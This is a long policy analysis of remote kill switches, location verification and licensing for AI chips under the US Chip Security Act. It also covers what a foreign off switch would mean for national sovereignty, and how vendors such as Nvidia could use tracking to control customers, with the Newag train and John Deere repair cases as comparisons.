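A location check alone can't switch off a chip. If the chip answers too slowly or not at all, it keeps working and somebody gets a report. Switching it off remotely would require extra firmware that lets the chip run only if it passes the check. Nvidia says its GPUs have no such feature. But they already contain several of the parts an off switch would need, and the June text of the Chip Security Act doesn't forbid adding the rest.

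### From checking a chip to controlling it

Before anyone could disable the chip remotely, an engineer would have to put a rule inside it, such as "run only if permission arrived in the last 30 days". In a location check the chip proves its identity to a server, but here the server must also prove its identity to the chip. The chip needs the public key of whoever grants permission so that it can detect forgeries. Each permission must also carry an expiry date or a fresh random number, or the operator could record one and replay it forever.

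The rule works only if the operator can't delete it. Manufacturers guard against deletion with secure boot, which makes the chip load only firmware that carries the manufacturer's signature. They also need rollback protection, which stops an operator from reinstalling firmware that the manufacturer signed before the rule existed. If the rule depends on a date, the chip also needs a clock that the operator can't turn back.

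A remote off switch is more effective if the chip needs a steady stream of permissions to keep running. An operator could block a "stop" command at the firewall or by unplugging the cable, but blocking the permissions in the same way would make the chip stop.

### Expiring licences, locked start-ups and restricted modes

The best-known proposal in Congress comes from Bill Foster, a former particle physicist who has also designed computer chips. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (May 2025) described his plan for rules that would track exported chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting. The second part would be technically harder, according to the article.

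In *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, Foster (2025) explained that a chip might check for a valid licence each time it started, and stop if it didn't have one. The chip wouldn't need a permanent connection, because the operator could renew the licence every six months and the chip could check the expiry date against its own trusted timer. Foster wanted this because tracking can't stop theft. He described a data centre in Singapore that passed an Nvidia inspection and was empty when the inspectors returned a week or two later.

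An issuer could not switch off a chip quickly by refusing to renew a six-month licence. If renewal dates are spread evenly over the year, a chip's licence has three months left on average when the issuer decides to cut off its owner. Foster's check also happens only at start-up, so a chip could keep running after its licence expired until a repair or power cut forced a restart. Shorter licences would take effect faster but would make lawful operators more dependent on the issuer's servers. If licences lasted one hour, a server outage of slightly over an hour would stop every chip in the system.

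A stricter design would require approval every time the chip starts. A smuggler would then have no unexpired permission to use up, but the design would work poorly in the many sensitive data centres that have no internet connection, because a technician restarting a server there would have to carry in an approval by hand.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a far more general system. It would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that handles all data passing in and out. This guarantee processor could check claims about how the owner uses the chip and, optionally, enforce rules. In one version, it would block the chip from operating unless it received a firmware update about every three months, to keep security fixes and rules current. Whoever signs the updates could therefore also stop a chip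 by withholding one.

The same system could enforce location limits by making chips stop when they can't confirm that they are near a trusted landmark. It could also require a licence only for computations above a certain size. A chip without a licence might then go into a restricted mode, in which it could still serve a small model but couldn't join thousands of others in a training run. This would disrupt a hospital much less than an AI developer.

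Petrie and colleagues also describe an enclosure that could blow microscopic fuses if it detected tampering, leaving the chip permanently unusable. They keep this system separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

### Stopping a chip by not replying

Any design that needs a landmark's reply gives whoever runs the landmark power over the chips. Suppose a company has 8,000 chips at one site, and each goes into restricted mode after 24 hours without a signed reply from a landmark server. The landmark's host could stop this one customer by setting the server to ignore requests that carry those chips' certificates, without breaking into the chips or sending them anything. A day later, all 8,000 would be in restricted mode, while every other customer's chips would run normally.

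If the design hid the certificates from the host, the host could instead ignore requests from the site's network addresses or delay its replies. Delaying each reply by 20 milliseconds would add 2,000 km to the chips' calculated maximum distance from the server, so they could fail the check without having moved.

The company would have trouble showing that the host did this on purpose, since deliberate silence looks the same as a broken cable or an overloaded server. The host could also do serious damage without stopping all 8,000 chips. Chips in a large training run work in step, so the loss of a few can halt the whole job until the operator swaps in spares and restarts from a saved copy. A host that stopped a few more each day could make the site nearly useless for training.

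The number of hosts needed to stop a chip also depends on how many landmarks are near enough and how many must reply. If a reply from any one of five landmarks is enough, all five hosts would have to cooperate. If the chip needs three replies to fix its position and only three landmarks are near enough, any one host can stop it. Anonymous signals and landmarks under shared control could also make it harder to single out a customer.

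Without a rule inside the chip, a silent landmark would cause only a failed check, though repeated failures could threaten the operator's future purchases.

### What Nvidia can already do

In August 2025, Nvidia wrote in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". The company argued that a built-in switch would be a single point of failure that hackers could exploit, and noted that its GPUs run in medical scanners and air-traffic radar systems as well as data centres. It compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

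Outsiders can't fully confirm NVIDIA's denial because much of the firmware is proprietary, but nobody appears to have publicly demonstrated a kill switch in these chips. The denial is also narrower than its title suggests. NVIDIA objects to controls hardwired into a chip beyond the user's reach, but it defends optional software that the user controls, such as "find my phone" and "remote wipe". A licence check in updatable firmware would fall between the two if operators had to install it to stay eligible for new chips.

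Nvidia has weaker ways to put pressure on a customer, such as withholding updates. The chip would keep running its existing firmware and drivers, but problems would build up as newly discovered security holes went unpatched and new AI software began to require newer drivers. An operator with a stable workload might manage for a year or more. Withholding updates would stop a chip at once only if the chip had a rule like the one Petrie and colleagues describe.

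Revoking a chip's certificate would have a quicker but more limited effect. The chip would still compute, but Nvidia's attestation software would no longer verify it. This would matter most to customers who use confidential computing, which encrypts data while the chip is working on it. A bank's server, for example, might release the key to customer records only after a chip passes attestation. If Nvidia revoked the certificate, the server would withhold the key and the job couldn't start. Customers who didn't request attestation wouldn't notice anything, although the chip would presumably fail any location check that relied on the same certificate.

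A lapsed software licence is the closest thing to switching a chip off remotely. Nvidia's vGPU software, which divides one GPU among several virtual machines, checks for a licence when each machine starts. Without one, the machine runs normally for 20 minutes. Then the software slows its computing jobs and limits the GPU resources it can use until the machine obtains a licence. But the check is in the vGPU software, not the chip, so an operator that rents out whole GPUs can avoid it by using Nvidia's ordinary data-centre driver.

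A cloud company that depends on vGPU could lose much of its business within a day if its licences lapsed, while a neocloud that rents out whole servers for training would hardly be affected. Nvidia therefore can't simply turn off a foreign AI cluster with these tools, though it can make the cluster less secure and less useful over time.

### Does the Chip Security Act forbid a kill switch?

Supporters and opponents of the Chip Security Act have described it in opposite ways, partly because the wording has changed. The version Senator Cotton introduced in May 2025 (U.S. Senate, *Chip Security Act*, 2025) had no clause about kill switches. It ordered a study of additional mechanisms, including "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. If the Commerce Secretary found any of them appropriate, the department would have to require them within two years of finishing the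 study.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* concluded that manufacturers would in effect install a kill switch. This overstated the bill, which called for a study first and left the decision to the Secretary. But the concern was reasonable, because slowing or stopping a smuggled chip is the most obvious way to modify its functionality. Foster also said that the bill included a study of time-limited licences but did not mandate them.

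The June 2026 text is narrower. Huizenga dropped the phrase about modifying functionality from the list of methods to study. One aim of the study had been to "prevent, hinder, and detect" unauthorised use, and the corresponding aim is now only to detect illegal diversion. The June text also has a new clause on how to interpret the Act. Nothing in it "may be construed to direct the Secretary to" require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's capability or functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing means making a device behave differently when it leaves a permitted area.)

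The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that urged Congress to vote for the bill, says the clause "ensures" that required mechanisms don't affect how chips function. Both claims go further than the June wording, which doesn't oblige the Secretary to require a kill switch but doesn't prevent the Secretary from requiring one. An actual ban would say that the Secretary may not require such a mechanism.

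The supporters' reading still has some merit, because the first set of rules must concern mechanisms that verify whether a chip has been diverted, and a kill switch does not do that. If Commerce tried to include one, a manufacturer could argue in court that the department had exceeded its authority and cite the new clause as evidence of what Congress intended.

The later rules are a weaker point. Within two years of enactment, Commerce must assess possible enhancements, including any method it considers appropriate to prevent "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of the chips. It may then require enhanced mechanisms within another two years. A start-up lock would prevent unauthorised use, so Commerce could argue that it qualifies. Commerce could also argue that nothing had "directed" it to require a lock, because the Act would permit enhancements without ordering them.

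Commerce would first have to study the effect on performance and the risk of new vulnerabilities, and it would have to prioritize reducing cybersecurity risks. Under a separate clause, manufacturers would not have to change their hardware for location verification, but a lock in firmware might not require a hardware change.

The June text also leaves the government's other enforcement powers intact, including those under the Export Control Reform Act, the main US law on exports of civilian technology with military uses. BIS already attaches conditions to export licences. If it tried to make a remote lock one of them, the new clause would probably not settle whether it could, because the requirement would come from a different law. The clause also doesn't apply to a vendor that chooses to add a lock itself.

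Foster still wants mandatory licences. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) reports that he told MIT Technology Review he would introduce a stricter bill in 2027. It would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, and the system would verify the licence before the chip could connect, so Congress would be voting openly on an off switch.

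### How much engineering lies in between?

A timed check by itself can't affect a chip's operation, as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund points out. The group says a chip with such a check would keep processing AI workloads as designed even if someone moved it to another country. Foster, who wants both tracking and licences, also calls them independent of each other. Critics reply that a tracking system would already include most of what is needed to disable a chip. The table shows how much tracking and disablement have in common.

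| Part | Does a timed location check need it? | State of current Nvidia chips and systems |
|---|---|---|
| Secret key that identifies the chip | Yes | Present |
| Firmware that only the vendor can sign | Yes, to make the reply trustworthy | Present, but Foster found conflicting references to a debug mode that may bypass secure boot |
| Landmark servers and a registry | Yes | No mandatory system yet |
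| Public key that lets the chip recognise the permission-giver | Only if the chip checks the landmark's identity | A vendor could add it in firmware |
| Clock that the operator can't change | No | Present in Nvidia's GPU modules, according to Foster |
| Rule that stops or slows the chip | No | Absent, according to Nvidia |

Critics are partly right that mandatory tracking would make it easier to switch chips off from afar. Most of the parts needed inside the chip exist whether or not Congress mandates tracking, because vendors built keys and signed firmware for security and confidential computing. Outside the chip, tracking would add a network of servers that every exported chip must contact and a list of who owns each chip. Someone who wanted to disable a particular country's chips would need something like both.

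The missing rule could probably be added in firmware, without a new chip, at least on the latest models. Nvidia did something similar in 2021, when it sold gaming cards with a limiter that roughly halved their speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The driver, chip and firmware checked one another to keep owners from removing the limiter, but weeks later Nvidia accidentally released a test driver that switched it off on one model. The limiter didn't depend on a remote signal, but it shows that a vendor can restrict what a chip does after the sale and that such a restriction can easily fail.

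A lock that withstands smugglers would be much harder to build, because they have the chip in hand and can spend months attacking its firmware, clock and circuits. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of their design is feasible, but they acknowledge that several technical problems remain and that early versions may have to compromise on security. Foster would also have to ensure that any debug mode that bypasses secure boot is disabled on exported chips.

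An off switch is easier to use against a lawful operator than against a smuggler. A lawful operator has warranties and customers to protect, so it is unlikely to tamper with its own chips, and a crude lock that a smuggler could break in a week might stay in place for years. An off switch could therefore threaten honest customers well before it did much to prevent diversion.

The operator's main protection is that it can refuse new firmware. Tracking could weaken this protection, because attestation reveals which version each chip runs. If the rules accepted only chips with the latest approved firmware, an operator that refused an update containing a lock would fail its location checks and might lose access to new chips. Audits and company declarations, which the June text also accepts, wouldn't create this pressure unless auditors also checked firmware.

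## What does a foreign off switch mean for a country's sovereignty?

Sovereignty here means a state's ability to keep its essential computing running and confidential against another state's wishes. If a foreign government held an off switch, it could stop the machines that a country's hospitals, tax office or army depend on. It might also get its way in a dispute without using the switch. Tracking without an off switch mainly affects confidentiality.

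### Watching and cutting off

The best-known theory of this kind of power comes from the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*. They observe that global networks tend to develop hubs, a few points that are far better connected than the rest. Companies usually build hubs because they are efficient, but a state with legal authority over one can use it against other countries. It can watch what passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect. Their opening example is the sanctions on Iran that the United States reimposed in 2018. These penalised even foreign firms with no American presence, and they mattered largely because of the United States' importance to the global financial network.

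A state with authority over a hub also needs laws and agencies that can make the hub obey. Farrell and Newman compare financial messaging, through which banks arrange transfers, with the internet. In financial messaging, the United States and its allies could collect information and shut others out, as long as they agreed. On the internet, the United States didn't need its allies' consent to make companies hand over information, but it had no domestic institutions for demanding that other states be cut out of the network.

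The AI chip supply chain has obvious hubs, including Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. TSMC made over 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors as of 2023, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. But so far these hubs have mostly given the United States power over new chips, because a chip already installed abroad works without further permission.

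Mandatory tracking would extend that power to installed chips. If chips had to report regularly through servers under American authority, the United States would gain the panopticon effect. A rule that stopped a chip when its permission ran out would add the chokepoint effect. Under the June text of the Chip Security Act, Washington could demand information but would have no ready means of cutting anyone off, which is roughly the position Farrell and Newman describe for the internet. That may not reassure foreign governments much, since Congress or the Commerce Department can change a rule much faster than anyone can build a rival to Nvidia.

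Farrell and Newman were arguing against an older, more optimistic view, associated with Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, that networks have several hubs, dependence runs in both directions, and lopsided relationships even out as competitors fill the gaps. The chip market may eventually even out this way. Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the period in which concentrated manufacturing makes hardware controls workable is already shortening. But a government that buys chips this year will probably depend on them for several years, so it can't count on a more balanced market arriving in time.

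### Why an unused threat can work

*The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) describes the aim of weaponizing interdependence as gaining a bargaining advantage. A state can gain this advantage without cutting anyone off.

Suppose a country's national cloud has 100 units of computing capacity, of which 80 run on covered chips that a foreign government can disable. Essential services such as hospitals, tax collection and defence need 50 units, and universities and companies use the rest. Replacing the covered chips would take 18 months, with replacements arriving at a steady rate.

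If the foreign government disabled the chips, the country would have 20 units left on the first day. Even if it gave all of them to essential services, those services would still be 30 units short. Replacements would add about 4.4 units a month, so essential services would take nearly seven months to recover fully, and everyone else would wait longer.

Now suppose the foreign government demands that the country drop a regulation worth €200 million to it, and that a shutdown would cost €10 billion. If the country cares only about expected cost, it should concede when:

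probability of a shutdown × cost of a shutdown > cost of conceding

The threshold is €200 million ÷ €10 billion, or 2%. The country's ministers might be 95% sure that the threat is a bluff and still give way. Nobody would see a chip stop working, and the public might never hear about the threat. (The calculation leaves out the risk that giving way once invites more demands, which is a good reason to resist.)

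The country could strengthen its position in advance. If it could replace the chips in nine months, the cost of a shutdown might fall by half, and the threshold would rise to 4%. If only 50 of its 100 units ran on covered chips, the other 50 would be just enough for essential services, provided it could move those services quickly. A country can therefore protect itself without eliminating foreign chips, as long as it has enough independent capacity for its essential services. The national cloud in the example has less than half of that capacity.

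Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, thinks European fears of such a threat are overblown, because Washington can pressure allies in less self-destructive ways than making its most profitable companies stop serving them. Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, made a similar point to British members of parliament in the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). He said that technology is among America's greatest exports and that there is very little argument for cutting off an ally that buys it.

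This is a good reason to think deliberate blackmail over a minor dispute is unlikely. It is less convincing for a serious crisis, when a government may accept large commercial losses. It also doesn't apply to cut-offs that aren't meant to coerce the customer, which have already happened.

### Three real cut-offs

On 6 February 2025, President Trump imposed sanctions by executive order on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. In May, *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work* (Quell, 2025), an Associated Press article, cited court staff as saying that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address. Khan had to move to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider. Microsoft (2025) responded that it had never ceased or suspended its services to the court, but referred to "the disconnection of its sanctioned official", which leaves open whether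 Microsoft or the court disconnected him. Neither account gives an end date for the disconnection.

The ICC case shows that an American legal order can reach an official of an international court in Europe through an ordinary commercial supplier. It is weak evidence about chips, because it concerned one person's account on a service that Microsoft runs. A country couldn't replace thousands of chips as easily as Khan could change his email provider.

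Later that year, European Union sanctions had a similar effect. On 18 July 2025 the EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner, mainly because the Russian oil company Rosneft owned 49.13% of it, according to WorldECR (2025). Nayara owns about 8% of India's refining capacity and 7% of its fuel stations, S&P Global reports. Microsoft then suspended its services to Nayara. Nayara complained that it had lost access to its own data and tools although it had "fully paid-up licences", according to The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025).

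Nayara sued for breach of contract. According to Rediff (2025), the suspension began on Monday 28 July and ended at 10 a.m. on Wednesday, before the court had heard the case. The judges closed the case but allowed Nayara to return to court if the problem recurred.

Nayara's main complaint, according to WorldECR's *EU-sanctioned Indian refiner sues Microsoft over service suspension* (2025), was that Microsoft had acted on a "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions. If so, a supplier may cut off a customer because it is unsure what the law requires, even when no official has told it to. Europe can also contribute to such cutoffs as well as suffer them, since the sanctions here were European and the customer was Indian. The case suggests that a local court can help, at least when the supplier has a contract and a business to protect in the country.

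But Nayara's refinery kept running without Microsoft's services. It did cut production, which Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes to too little fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts. A chip without a permission rule is more like the refinery's own machinery than its email, because its owner can keep using it after the supplier withdraws.

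The third cut-off is the most relevant to chip tracking because it came from BIS. On 12 June 2026, the agency ordered the American AI developer Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after Fable 5's public launch. According to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, this was the first known use of export control authority against a particular frontier model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards.

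The order didn't cover American users, but they lost access too because Anthropic suspended both models for everyone. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss also stunted allies' cyber capabilities. On 26 June the Commerce Department let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and users regained access the next day. DW reports that by then Anthropic had agreed to conditions that included proactively detecting and addressing security risks.

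This shows that BIS can cut off an American AI product worldwide within hours, without publishing its reasons or exempting allies. It doesn't show that BIS could do the same to chips, because Anthropic was running the models for its customers and could stop, whereas foreign operators run their chips themselves.

Tracking could nevertheless make a future cut-off more tempting. The June order was damaging partly because it took a commercial product away from American customers as well as foreign ones. With a registry of exported chips, a government that had an off switch could single out one foreign ministry instead. Other countries would have more reason to believe a threat to impose such a narrow cut-off, because it would do less harm to the country imposing it.

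### What governments have said

The European Union has made the most specific request. Its most senior digital official, Roberto Viola, went to Washington in 2026 to sign the declaration of Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains. Reiners reports that Viola's "number one ask" was guaranteed access to advanced American chips and AI models, and that he came home without even an informal promise. France had held up EU membership until it received informal guarantees that Europe wouldn't have to copy American export controls on chips. European governments had therefore secured some freedom over their own exports, but no guarantee of supply from the United States.

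By November the United States wanted to turn Pax Silica into a wider economic security pact. EU countries objected to vague definitions and the risk to their regulatory autonomy, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). Reiners writes that Jacob Helberg, the State Department official responsible for the alliance, has dismissed Europe's hopes for technological sovereignty as backward and counterproductive.

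Individual politicians have been blunter than their governments. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green in the European Parliament, wrote in Euronews' *America can switch off the world's AI. Europe must adapt* (2026) that Europe was becoming a "digital colony between two AI empires". After the ICC case, Dutch MP Kathmann asked whether American sanctions could cost Dutch citizens their Microsoft accounts and bank accounts, according to Techzine's *Dutch parliament highly critical of Microsoft’s ICC blockade*. The British government, by contrast, noted Microsoft's denial and declined to comment further in a written answer of 8 July 2025 (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

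British members of parliament pressed harder in February 2026, a month after Trump had threatened eight NATO allies with tariffs over Greenland. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business and Trade Committee, asked what would stop the White House from going from tariffs to suspending cloud services. Milward pointed to data centres in Britain, contracts that commit Microsoft to defending government customers in American courts, and Azure Local, a product that can run some workloads for a time while disconnected. Azure Local is the most useful of these against an off switch. Data centres in Britain don't help if their machines need permission from abroad to run, and a lawsuit may take too long to protect services such as hospitals.

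In Asia, China has objected to AI chips most directly. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. CSIS reports that officials cited American experts' claims that the chips could track users' locations or be disabled remotely. China had other reasons to complain, since it wants its companies to buy domestic chips, but the episode shows that a proposal in Washington can quickly lead to accusations abroad.

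Gulf governments don't appear to have made comparable public complaints. This is weak evidence that they are content, because countries that want large shipments of American chips have little to gain by criticising the terms. CSIS forecasts that governments in Asia, the Middle East and parts of Europe will look for suppliers that offer more sovereignty.

Most of the European complaints concern cloud services and AI models, and few mention location checks. A closer precedent for chips may be the F-35, an American fighter jet that depends on American software. CSIS reports that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered or backed away from buying it, partly because of the control that software gives the United States. Rising costs also played a part, so it's hard to say how much the software mattered.

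### The same concern in the United States

The US government has made a similar argument about one of its own suppliers. In March 2026 the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk (Arab News, *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order*, 2026). The company had sought assurances that the military wouldn't use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the department refused any restrictions. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the label by two votes to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk.

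A foreign defence ministry could apply the same reasoning to a chip whose vendor can change its firmware, particularly if the vendor must also obey another government. The parallel isn't exact, because the court was reviewing a military purchasing decision about AI models. In August a Californian court had found a related designation unconstitutional, and Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case it lost. Still, American officials will find it harder to dismiss foreign worries about vendor control after winning a case with much the same argument.

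### Doesn't every buyer already depend on the United States?

Supporters of tracking can fairly reply that foreign operators already depend on American export licences, spare parts and software updates. Even without tracking, the US government could hurt a country's AI industry by refusing to license more chips. On this view, tracking adds little to a dependence that buyers accepted long ago.

The national cloud example shows what this reply leaves out. The table compares a ban on new chips and spares with a shutdown of the chips already installed. The figures for the ban assume that about 0.45% of chips fail each year, the rate found in the data centre with 1,056 GPUs, and that the country can't replace the failed chips.

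| Time after the decision | Capacity left under a sales ban | Capacity left after a shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| First day | 100 units | 20 units |
| 6 months | 99.8 units | 47 units |
| 12 months | 99.6 units | 73 units |
| 18 months | 99.3 units | 100 units, all on other suppliers' chips |

A sales ban would stop the cloud from growing, and it would gradually fall behind its rivals. Missing security updates would add to the harm. But essential services would keep running, and the government would have 18 months to negotiate or find another supplier. After a shutdown, it would have to decide within days which hospitals to prioritize. The reply therefore holds for tracking without an off switch, which leaves the country in the left-hand column, though with less confidentiality, but it fails if tracking develops into remote disablement.

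A more positive reply is that tracking could help buyers get more chips. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, argues in *The Chip Security Act: A Bipartisan Solution to Chip Smuggling* (2025) that confidence about where chips go is essential to spreading American AI technology. Suppose BIS will tolerate the diversion of at most 500 chips a year through a country. If it expects one chip in 20 to be diverted, it can approve 10,000 a year. Regular checks that reduce the expected loss to one in 100 would let it approve 50,000.

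This could easily be worth the loss of confidentiality to a country that wants computing power more than independence. But the extra chips would also be covered chips. If the country in the example used them to double its national cloud, 180 of its 200 units would depend on the foreign government's goodwill, up from 80 of 100. Its independent capacity would still be 20 units, so it would be no better protected.

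The larger shipments are also only a possibility. According to CSIS, the Chip Security Act as introduced let the Commerce Secretary recommend changes to export rules based on how well buyers complied. Such a recommendation doesn't oblige BIS to approve anything. CSIS would prefer a voluntary scheme that gives streamlined access to firms that verify their chips. Reiners wants Washington to go further and guarantee allies' access to American AI technology. A later administration could break that guarantee, but it would have to do so openly, whereas BIS can now refuse a licence without breaking any promise.

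## Could a vendor use tracking to control its customers?

Nvidia can already put pressure on its customers without tracking, because it sells a scarce product and decides who gets it. Tracking could extend that control to chips it has already sold. If a chip abroad has to pass regular checks to stay within the rules, the company that runs the checks could use them to discourage resale, favour its own repair service or learn what its customers are planning. Nvidia has many of the technical means to do this, but nobody appears to have shown that it has done so.

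### Control before the sale

According to a report in The Information relayed by Faisal, Nvidia now asks neoclouds to list their customers and how much capacity each one needs before it allocates any chips. Nvidia can also take chips back if the data centre they're meant for falls behind schedule. Nvidia declined to comment and hasn't published the requirements. Nvidia was also telling data-centre partners to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese firms, according to a Financial Times report covered by Stan (2026) in *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*.

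Export controls explain much of this, since they give a vendor good reason to ask who will use its chips, but a customer list is as useful for sales as for compliance. Nvidia has disclosed potential purchasing commitments of up to $32 billion to neoclouds, which depend partly on its approval. It therefore has a financial interest in some neoclouds while collecting their competitors' customer lists, and it could steer a large AI developer from one neocloud to another.

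Nvidia's control over supply gives it leverage only over customers who want more chips. An operator content with the chips it has can ignore Nvidia's wishes, at least for a few years, but tracking would weaken that independence.

### Control after the sale

The table lists six ways a vendor could use an identity and location system commercially, with the feature each would need.

| Commercial use | What the vendor would need | Does it exist? |
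|---|---|---|
| Blocking resale | Power to refuse verification to a chip's new owner | Partly: Nvidia reviews applications to Fleet Intelligence, but no US law yet requires verification |
| Taxing resale | The same power, plus a transfer fee | No known fee |
| Refusing independent repair | Firmware that rejects unapproved parts, or a repair tool that outsiders can't get | Nvidia controls the firmware, but there is no known lock on parts |
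| Tying support to monitoring | A list of enrolled customers | Yes |
| Pricing by region | Reliable locations and a penalty for moving chips | Partly: Nvidia has a location tool but no known penalty of this kind |
| Learning rivals' plans | Usage data or customer lists | Yes, for some neoclouds |

A vendor has a motive to restrict resale because used chips compete with new ones. The used market is growing. Faisal reports that thousands of Nvidia's B300 chips, bought for data centres that Chinese companies were going to rent, have gone up for resale since BIS announced its November rule. Huizenga's June text covers resales between foreign companies. If the required mechanism were Nvidia's software, such a sale would depend on Nvidia accepting the buyer's application.

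The vendor could also let the sale proceed and charge for it. The most it could charge is roughly:

maximum fee = price of a verified used chip − price of an unverified one

Suppose a used chip sells for $20,000 if a foreign buyer can get it verified. Without verification it sells for $12,000, because the owner has to ship it back to the United States, where the June text doesn't apply. The vendor could charge almost $8,000 for verification before the owner preferred to ship the chip. However, Nvidia would bear some of that cost, because buyers who expect a poor resale price will offer less for new chips, and lenders that accept chips as collateral will lend less against them.

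Regional pricing fails if traders can buy chips where they are cheap and resell them where they are expensive. If a chip costs $30,000 in Brazil and $40,000 in Germany, and moving it costs $1,000, a trader makes $9,000. A timed check gives only a rough location, but that is easily enough to distinguish Brazil from Germany, so the vendor could refuse support or further supply to anyone whose chips had moved. Export licences already make this trade difficult, which limits how much control tracking would add.

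Location data is less useful for restricting repairs, because a timed check can't distinguish an independent workshop from a data centre a few kilometres away. Attestation would work better, because a vendor could decide that a chip fails it if an outside workshop has reinstalled the firmware. The June text would give companies reasonable time to "verify or repair" a failed security mechanism before the failure had to be reported to BIS, but it doesn't say who may carry out the repair. If only the vendor has the tools, an operator depends on the vendor to stay within the rules.

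Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia already ties official partner status in Southeast Asia to monitoring. The data could help Nvidia negotiate with customers. An operator whose chips are busy 98% of the time urgently needs more chips, and a supplier that knows this has little reason to offer a discount. If usage fell steadily, Nvidia might suspect that the customer was moving work to a competitor's chips and make a better offer.

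### Who decides whether a chip passes?

A verifier can check a chip's signature with only the chip's public key. It also needs to know whether the chip's certificate is still valid and which firmware versions are acceptable, and it relies on the manufacturer for both. Nvidia publishes tools that let customers run these checks on their own servers, but the tools still get this information from Nvidia. Without it, an outsider can confirm that a particular chip signed a statement but can't decide whether the chip passes.

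A chip vendor that ran the tracking checks would have a conflict of interest. Car makers don't normally decide whether used cars may stay on the road, since they would profit from failing old ones. The vendor would be judging used chips that compete with its new ones, repairs that compete with its own service, and customers whose rivals it may have backed. An operator that was wrongly failed would have to appeal to the same company. Open verification, or keys held by an independent body, would remove most of this conflict.

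### Newag's trains

A dispute in Poland shows how a manufacturer's software might use location to enforce a rule about repairs. Lower Silesian Railways, a regional operator, sent its Impuls trains to an independent workshop, Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS), instead of to their manufacturer, Newag. Some of the trains then wouldn't start. SPS brought in Dragon Sector, a group of security researchers, who reported in December 2023 that they had found software locks in 24 of the 29 Impuls trains they examined, including trains belonging to other operators.

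The code blocked trains that were in an independent repair shop or had travelled a million kilometres, according to the researchers' account in Rollingstock World. Techdirt's *Train Maker Sues Hackers For Exposing Dodgy Efforts* explains that some locks relied on a GPS tracker and others on the serial numbers of replacement parts. The researchers also found that a sequence of buttons in the cab released the lock, until a software update removed this option.

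Newag denies that it disabled the trains. In its chronology of the affair, Newag (2025) argues that it can't be responsible for faults caused by unauthorised interference with the control system. This is hard to reconcile with the concession, reported in Woźniak's *Newag admits*, that the researchers did not modify the trains' software.

Newag sued SPS and the researchers. A copyright case began in Warsaw in August 2024, and by 2025 the company was seeking $1.7 million in one court and $1.36 million in another, according to Techdirt. Rollingstock World reported in 2024 that Polish prosecutors and the antitrust authority had taken up the matter. None of these reports mentions a judgment on who installed the locks, so the claim against Newag remains an allegation, though detailed technical evidence supports it.

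If the researchers are right, Newag needed only a position sensor and a rule in the firmware. It didn't need a connection to the trains, and Dragon Sector told Railway Technology that nobody could update the trains' software remotely. A chip vendor can distribute new firmware over the internet, so it could introduce a lock years after the sale, although the operator could refuse to install it. A chip has no GPS receiver, so a lock based on serial numbers is a more realistic comparison than one based on location.

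### John Deere's repair software

Deere & Company, the American maker of John Deere tractors, restricted repairs by limiting access to its repair software. Many repairs to its modern tractors require Service ADVISOR, a program that can recalibrate the machine and reprogram its electronic controls. Deere gave the full version only to its authorised dealers. Farmers and independent mechanics got a weaker version that couldn't reprogram the controls.

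The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, sued Deere in January 2025, accusing it of monopolising these repairs. Five states eventually joined the case. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the complaint cites internal Deere documents that described the restrictions as a way to sell more parts. Deere argued that it couldn't monopolise repairs because its dealers carried them out. Judge Iain Johnston rejected that argument on 9 June 2025. He held that the test was whether Deere had the power to control prices or exclude competitors, and Deere controlled who could use the tool.

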